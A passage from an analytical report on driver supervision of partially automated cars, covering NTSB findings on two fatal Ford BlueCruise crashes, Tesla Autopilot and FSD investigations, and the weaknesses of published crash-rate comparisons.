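NHTSA eventually blamed a mismatch between the car's abilities and its safeguards. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took strong control of the car, which gave drivers more confidence than comparable systems did, but it had weak controls on how drivers used it. The agency saw this mismatch in crashes where drivers had disengaged from driving and in crashes where Teslas left the road in slippery conditions in which Tesla advised against using Autopilot.

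NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash without finding a defect. Seven years later, on 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall after discussions with the agency. The recall covered every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla concluded that in certain circumstances the system's controls may be insufficient to keep drivers supervising.

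Tesla's remedy was a software update that added safeguards. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a new one, called a recall query, into whether the update was adequate.

### San Antonio: 24 February 2024

The two BlueCruise crashes are the best documented of all these cases, because a camera had been tracking the drivers' eyes.

The first driver was a 44-year-old man on his way home to Houston in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which he had bought new and driven nearly 12,000 miles. At 9:48 p.m. he was on Interstate 10 with the car in hands-free mode, following directions on the center screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit for driving. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. The Mach-E's driver told police,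 "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He showed no signs of intoxication.

An attentive driver could have seen the Honda. The road was straight and lit, some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the view was clear for 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Mach-E's speed. A woman in a Chevrolet had reached the same spot 5 to 15 seconds earlier and changed lanes in time. She was driving by hand, in a car without cruise control. This is as close to a controlled comparison as a crash investigation gets, since the road, darkness and obstacle were the same. But she was only one driver, and she said she had narrowly escaped. A driver studying a map might have hit the Honda even without automation.

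The monitoring system stored the driver's last five seconds of glances. The distances below assume that the car held a steady 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of the glance | Distance to the Honda when it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Center screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 metres |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 metres |
| 3.2 | Center screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 metres |
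| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 metres |
| 1.2 | Center screen | 1.0 second | 40 metres |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the Mach-E needed 80 metres to stop, so the brakes had to take hold 2.4 seconds before impact. He was then halfway through his second look at the screen. His last chance to see the Honda in time to stop was a 0.4-second glance at the road between his first and second looks, which began 1.2 seconds before the brakes had to take hold.

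The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that suggests how much time the man in San Antonio would have needed to respond. Drivers who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard ahead, and none crashed. Those who had looked for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds, and some crashed. If the man had recognized the Honda in that glance and taken 1.5 seconds to brake, he would still have hit it, but at about 26 mph. He could also have steered around it, as the Chevrolet driver did.

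Throughout these five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each of his glances at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for tasks on built-in displays, and each glance at the road restarted Ford's timer.

The NTSB attributes his distraction to overreliance on the automation. No data can show that directly, and people driving by hand also crash while reading maps. Better evidence is that BlueCruise alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away from the road continuously for five or eight seconds (the records do not show which). Few people would look away for that long while steering at 75 mph.

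### Would an earlier alert have prevented the crash?

The NTSB's figure for time spent looking away is 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds the final four seconds to two earlier periods of five to eight seconds, each of which set off an alert. This total is too high because the first period was mostly over before the 30 seconds began. Counting only the time within the 30 seconds gives about 10 to 13 seconds.

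Both figures reach Euro NCAP's limit of ten seconds looking away from the road in any 30. He would have reached it earlier, because the two spells total 10 to 16 seconds in the 30 seconds up to the second alert. This assumes he didn't look at the road for two full seconds between them, which would have reset the count. A car that followed the rule would therefore probably have warned him about eight seconds before impact, or slightly earlier.

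Ford's system warned the driver eight seconds before impact, with a chime and a message. The Honda was then 267 metres away and in plain view, and he had more than five and a half seconds before he needed to brake. The records do not show what he did for the next three seconds, but he was then looking at the screen again. Euro NCAP's three-second limit on a single look away from the road would have triggered the same alert two to five seconds earlier. He already had enough time to brake, so an earlier chime alone would probably not have saved the Honda's driver.

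If BlueCruise had kept chiming until the driver had watched the road for two seconds, he would have been much more likely to notice that the Honda was not moving. A system could also have slowed the car or handed back the steering after a second long lapse within 21 seconds. The crashes on Volvo's track suggest that either measure might still have failed.

### Philadelphia: 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph. The Elantra driver had pulled up to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

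The Mach-E's 23-year-old driver had her eyes toward the windshield for the last five seconds before impact, and the driver-monitoring system rated her attentive with high confidence. The system's only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB later tested Ford's software, it classified a driver looking at a phone in that position as looking at the road.

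The object was probably a phone, but her records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not get the phone to check which apps she had open. BlueCruise had alerted her 26 seconds before impact for looking away. The NTSB thinks she then held the phone where it would not set off another alert. If so, the monitoring led her to move the phone but not to put it down.

The driver's alcohol use makes this crash weaker evidence about automation. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter when she crashed, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though investigators could not establish when. A person that drunk might well have hit the Elantra while driving by hand. BlueCruise may even have kept her in her lane until the crash, but it also held her speed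 at over 70 mph.

The speed left little time for anyone to respond. The driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 160 metres away if nothing blocked her view. At 72 mph the car needed 74 metres to stop, which left her 2.7 seconds to notice the Elantra and start braking. At 45 mph she would have had 6.5 seconds.

She may have had less time than that. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. The NTSB could not tell when it had moved out of her line of sight, because the BlueCruise computer stored only the last two seconds before the crash. If the Genesis hid the Elantra until those two seconds began, the Mach-E was then 64 metres away, and even a sober driver watching the road could not have stopped from 72 mph. At 45 mph, the same driver would have had 1.7 seconds to start braking. The NTSB found only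 that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time at least to begin avoiding the Elantra.

Ford's software allowed the speeding. The Mach-E had a version of cruise control that adapts to speed limits, but BlueCruise worked without it, and the feature was apparently off. Even when on, it let drivers exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so the driver could still have approached the Elantra at 65 mph. BlueCruise also worked hands-free in the work zone despite the reduced speed limit.

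### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. For San Antonio, it listed the inability of the car's systems to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and the poor integration of Ford's speed control with BlueCruise.

Besides the changes to driver monitoring described earlier, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only when automatic emergency braking is on, and to restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for partial automation that cover maximum speeds, misuse, and designs that keep drivers involved. In letters dated 14 April 2026, it requested replies within 90 days.

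In two further recommendations to NHTSA, the NTSB asks for new partially automated cars to record whether the automation was on and which alerts the driver received, and to notify the manufacturer automatically after a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. The BlueCruise computer stored nothing about the San Antonio crash. Without Ford's help, the police could not have established that the automation was on in either case.

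The manufacturer may hear about some crashes only by chance, which is another reason these cases cannot provide a crash rate. CBT News reported before the NTSB's hearing that BlueCruise was in 2.5 million vehicles, which had driven more than 500 million highway miles. Dividing the known crashes by that distance would be misleading if some crashes are missing from the count.

The NTSB has more confidence in design than in instructions. It says that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in these two crashes or in the Tesla cases, which suggests that training would not have prevented them. This finding is well supported for San Antonio, where the driver knew his car and could describe how BlueCruise worked. The evidence does not establish it for Philadelphia, because investigators never interviewed the driver and could not find out how much experience she had with the car. Design also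 has limits, since BlueCruise let both drivers share the steering but neither was steering when steering was needed. Homendy said that she leaves lane centering off in her own Subaru because "I will get distracted."

Better automatic braking would make the outcome depend less on the driver. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest level of confidence. A federal standard that applies to most new vehicles from September 2029 requires automatic braking to avoid a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to 90 mph. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB calculated that a car able to stop just in time from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it were travelling at 74 mph and braked equally hard from the same distance. In one study of rear-end crashes, the probability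 of a serious or fatal injury was 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. But the standard sets no minimum speed reduction for cars travelling faster than 62 mph, so the benefit could be smaller.

Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". The statement about alcohol is misleading for the San Antonio crash, where the drunk driver was in the car that the BlueCruise vehicle hit, and the man supervising BlueCruise was apparently sober.

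Ford also told Noble that BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later work only when automatic braking is on. This requirement meets part of one recommendation, but it would not have changed either crash, because both drivers had left automatic braking on and it did not react. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that, according to the NTSB, even the latest versions would not have prevented the crashes. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025 and had not finished it when the NTSB reported.

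### Open investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The BlueCruise drivers failed to respond to stationary cars. NHTSA's current investigations of Tesla's FSD also cover sudden errors by the automation and whether a driver could have caught them.

NHTSA opened its investigation of traffic violations in October 2025 with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to TribLive. Some Teslas ran red lights, and others drove against traffic while changing lanes. NHTSA wrote that FSD sometimes moved into an opposing lane "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". The agency is examining what warnings drivers received, how much time they had to respond, and whether FSD recognizes traffic signals and displays them correctly to the driver.

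A driver who has several seconds to notice that the car is not slowing for a red light can reasonably be expected to brake. If the car stops and then pulls away while the light is still red, or swerves across the center line, the driver may have less than a second to react. Errors that leave so little time set the minimum miss rate described earlier.

The 58 reports do not provide a miss rate either, because drivers may not bother to report an error they corrected easily.

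NHTSA needs Tesla's records to take its investigation further. In December 2025, it formally asked Tesla for information, including about the adequacy of FSD's warnings (NHTSA, 2025). The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but in March the agency gave Tesla more time for some of them (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

A second investigation, which NHTSA opened after four reported crashes and upgraded in March 2026, concerns poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and fog or glare from a low sun can obscure their view. NHTSA will assess whether the system detects this and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). Supervision is also weakest in these conditions, because the same glare may blind the driver.

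More crashes have followed. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man, and that the company's data show its driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from federal filings. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. To judge how well a driver supervised the car, one would need to know when the car began to go wrong, what the driver could see and when the driver reacted, but the public records of these crashes contain redactions.

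## Crash rates and insurance claims

Crash investigators reconstruct individual failures of supervision, but we need crash rates to tell whether supervised automation makes driving safer overall. Cars with partial automation tend to crash less than cars without it. Much of the difference seems to come from automatic braking, better headlights, easier roads and newer cars, and it is unclear whether the automation itself reduces crashes. There is far less data on whether closely monitored drivers crash less than loosely monitored ones.

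### Nissan and BMW

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. In 2021 it compared vehicles with different combinations of features, using Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. IIHS (2024) describes the results and a newer study of the same vehicles by Jessica Cicchino, its head of research.

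Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, or ProPILOT Assist, which adds steering, showed no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Those with Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's partial automation, showed no further statistically significant reduction.

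HLDI could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, or what kind of road the crash happened on, so a real effect would be easy to miss. If the trips on which people use the automation would otherwise produce 10% of all claims, halving the crashes on those trips would cut total claims by only 5%, and doubling them would raise the total by 10%. A study that finds no clear change therefore does not rule out a fair amount of benefit or harm.

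Cicchino used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to look for a benefit of partial automation that might not show up in overall crash counts. She counted only the kinds of crash that the technology might prevent, and separated limited-access highways from other roads.

| Equipment on the Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with no crash-avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | 49% fewer |
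| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% fewer |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% fewer |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that ProPILOT Assist prevented about a sixth of the crashes that still occurred with adaptive cruise control. Rogues with both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than unequipped Rogues, while lane departure prevention alone made no significant difference.

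But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch on ProPILOT Assist. Below 37 mph, it steers only when the car is following another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference, and Cicchino suspected the headlights. Rogues of that age had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The gap in crash rates was also widest in the dark. For the BMWs, she could study only lane-departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing frontal crashes. She found no significant effect on any type of road.

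Unlike most newer figures, these studies compare all the driving in equipped and unequipped cars, so owners cannot distort the result by using the automation only when driving is easy. However, the cars were five to eleven years old by 2024, and their systems were far simpler than those that can now drive across a city.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes crash figures for FSD, a much newer system. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the first figure comes from 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada.

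Tesla argues that the driver and system together outperform a driver alone. *Article 39*, its dashboard of evidence for European regulators, says that FSD's safety depends on the software's driving ability, constant attention and predictable behavior, on the driver taking over when necessary, and on monitoring that keeps the driver engaged.

Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters (2026) that Tesla is comparing one average human with another who is using FSD. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than people. For a supervised system, though, the crash rate of the driver and software together is the right measure. The problem is that Tesla compares it with the crash rate of average drivers, which is a lower standard than that of attentive drivers.

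The two rates also cover different crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but used a federal rate for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of them milder. Tesla had claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with FSD or Autopilot on. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, counted only airbag crashes in both rates for Reuters, the figure fell to about three times. He does not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and in the years between, nearly all manufacturers added features such as automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring.

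Tesla's customers may also differ from other drivers. Teslas built before 2014, which have neither FSD nor modern safety features, travel 776,000 miles between major collisions on roads other than highways. That is about 50% more than Tesla's figure for the average American vehicle, 505,000 miles. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, suggests that the owners of these older Teslas may drive better or in safer places, or that Tesla may miss some of their crashes.

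A fairer comparison is between FSD and Teslas that people drive manually with automatic braking and similar features. Koopman calculates that this comparison reduces FSD's claimed advantage on highways from about 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

### Adjusting for road type

Drivers use automation mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, calculated how much this affects Tesla's older Autopilot figures. In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on and 48.8 when people drove manually with active safety features, an apparent reduction of 51%.

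However, MIT's recordings of Tesla drivers suggest that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a large study of ordinary American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways. If that ratio also holds for Autopilot, and *x* is its crash rate on freeways, then

0.93*x* + 0.07 × 2.01*x* = 23.9.

This gives about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. The last step is to apply these rates to the national mix of driving, which is 28% freeway and 72% other roads:

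0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 ≈ 38.6.

The manual rate barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual miles already resembled the national mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrank from 51% to 22%. Across the eleven quarters Goodall examined, the adjustment reduced the average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

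The 10% is a rough estimate, because Goodall had to treat every road with a speed limit of at least 55 mph as a freeway and the mileage shares came from 28 cars, many driven around Boston. If Autopilot performs worse than people do on ordinary streets, the ratio of 2.01 and the adjusted crash rate are both too low for Autopilot. Goodall also adjusted for age, because few Tesla owners are young drivers, who crash most. This raised the crash rates by about 11%, which matters mainly for comparisons with the general public.

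Researchers also cannot simply extend the series to later years, because in January 2022 Tesla revised its past reports to fit new categories and adjusted some of the numbers (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*).

Tesla now reports its crash rates by road type. These are its North American figures for January to October 2025, and the rates for manual driving are again for cars with active safety features.

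| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles with FSD | Per million miles by hand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Across all roads, the crash rate is 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving. If FSD kept its crash rate on each type of road but was used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, the reduction would be 48%. The mix of roads therefore explains less of the gap than it did for Autopilot.

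### Easy miles and late takeovers

Two trips on the same road can still differ greatly in difficulty. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. If a driver switches FSD off in heavy rain or before a confusing junction, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

FSD can have a much lower crash rate than manual driving simply because fewer of its miles are hard. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, 10% of the miles on a certain type of road are hard, and crashes are ten times as frequent on hard miles as on easy ones. If the crash rate on easy miles is 1, someone who drives everything by hand has a rate of 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If only 2% of the miles people drive with FSD are hard, its rate is 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, which is 38% lower.

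Choices like these could account for much of the 40 to 50% reductions on three of Tesla's four types of road. The 69% reduction on arterials is harder to explain this way, because on the same assumptions even drivers who used FSD only on easy miles would appear just 47% safer. But the cars also differ, since the FSD figures cover only Teslas with Hardware 4, a newer onboard computer, while Tesla's definition of the manual group doesn't have that restriction.

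Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Both limits include crashes in which the driver never reacts, like the BlueCruise crashes. Tesla's limit leaves out some crashes in which the driver notices the danger and takes over but fails to regain control, which is also a failure of supervision.

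Moving crashes between the groups mainly affects FSD's rate, because the manual group is much larger. Tesla's figures include 382 major collisions with FSD and 12,668 during manual driving. If 100 of the manual crashes belonged with FSD, its total would rise by 26% and the manual total would fall by less than 1%. A thirty-second limit is probably too long, since a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time and may have left the highway. Tesla could show how much the choice of limit matters by publishing its results for several limits.

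Some severe crashes never reach Tesla's database. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the damage prevented the car from sending any data. These missing crashes make Tesla's crash rate look better against national statistics. They distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving only if they are more common with one than the other.

There is much less data for Europe. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles in five countries. Manually driven Teslas would have about 32 major collisions over that distance at the American rate, so a rate 4.1 times lower would mean only about eight.

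### Gaps in American crash reporting

Outside researchers cannot settle these questions with federal data. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital, if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The NTSB found that by December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford had filed 35. Nine manufacturers had filed fewer than ten each.

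Tesla and Ford learn about crashes in different ways, so their reports do not show that Ford's drivers are 70 times safer because a camera watches them. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of Tesla's reports began that way. Ford's data programs do not transmit whether an airbag deployed. At most two of Ford's 35 reports began with data from the car, while 16 came from drivers or their representatives. The Mach-E in the Philadelphia crash called 911 automatically, but the data it sent Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. NHTSA's order requires manufacturers to report only crashes they know about, and does not require them to have a way of finding out.

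American rules do not require cars to record the state of the automation either. In 2024 NHTSA increased the time before a crash that event data recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but did not add automation to the data they must store. It planned to propose a further rule covering partial automation, then dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union requires recorders in new cars to store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in effect includes automatic steering. Without such a record, police may log a crash under automation as an ordinary one, and it is then counted among the crashes of human drivers.

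NHTSA also doesn't collect the number of miles people drive with the automation on, so the reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The NTSB asked for these mileages in 2017. Two senators requested them in June 2026, along with the number of vehicles, the type of road and the conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). According to their letter, NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare manufacturers.

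### Ford's billion miles

Dnistran reports a billion hands-free miles for BlueCruise, but without a reliable count of crashes, that figure measures only how much the system is used. Dividing it by Ford's 35 crash reports gives one report per 29 million miles, more than five times the distance between Tesla's major collisions with FSD. But the reports run only to December 2025, while the miles run to autumn 2026. The reports can also include crashes in BlueCruise's hands-required mode, which the mileage excludes. Nobody knows how many crashes Ford never heard about.

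Deaths are harder to overlook, and three of Ford's reports involve a fatal crash. Even if there were no others, three fatal crashes in a billion miles would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 8.8 per billion miles. The total also combines five years of changing software. Ford says the current version stays engaged eight times longer than the first, so drivers may supervise the two versions very differently.

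General Motors claims 700 million hands-free miles without an at-fault crash. Koopman notes that this claim covers only at-fault crashes. The result also depends on who assigns the blame, because the driver of a partially automated car is responsible even when the software errs.

A matched comparison would count the same kinds of crash on the same highways in similar Fords that people drive by hand. Reuters reports that Waymo similarly compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the roads and neighborhoods they use.

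### Testing whether monitoring prevents crashes

Even a perfect comparison of cars with and without automation would not isolate the effect of monitoring. Comparing brands does not isolate it either, because brands differ not only in monitoring but also in their software, their customers and the roads their cars are driven on.

Tesla reports that its monitoring system had warned the driver in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD, and takes this as a sign that drivers were attentive. But a lenient monitor would also issue few warnings. Ford's system rated the San Antonio driver attentive while he spent most of his time looking at a screen.

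A better test would vary only the alerts. A manufacturer could randomly set some cars to warn drivers after three seconds of looking away and others after five, then compare their crash rates. It would have to count every crash, including those with the automation off. Otherwise, drivers who disliked the stricter alerts might drive by hand whenever they wanted to use their phones, and their crashes would be left out of the results.

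Such a test needs a great many miles. Let *R* be the crash rate with strict alerts divided by the rate with lenient ones. If both groups drive equally far, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

(2.8 ÷ ln *R*)² × (1 + 1/*R*)

crashes in the lenient group. For a 20% reduction (*R* = 0.8), that is about 350. At one major collision per 5 million miles, each group would have to drive nearly 1.8 billion miles. To detect a halving, 250 million each would do. Tesla's customers covered 1.9 billion miles with FSD in the first ten months of 2025, so Tesla could detect a halving within months and a 20% reduction in under two years. Including miles driven by hand would lengthen the test, because the alerts have little effect on them.

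Instead of randomizing, a company could compare crash rates before and after an update that tightened the alerts. Neither the IIHS studies of Nissans and BMWs nor Tesla's dashboard makes this comparison. The update from the 2023 Autopilot recall would be an obvious case to study if researchers could separate the effect of the new alerts from that of other software changes.

In January 2017 NHTSA announced, based on a before-and-after study of Teslas, that the rate of airbag crashes had fallen by almost 40% after cars received Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Researchers sued for the underlying data and repeated the analysis. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* concluded that the finding was not well-founded. The problem was the mileage figures, which were needed to establish how far each car had traveled when it received the software. A study of new alerts would need a reliable odometer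 reading from every car on the day they took effect.
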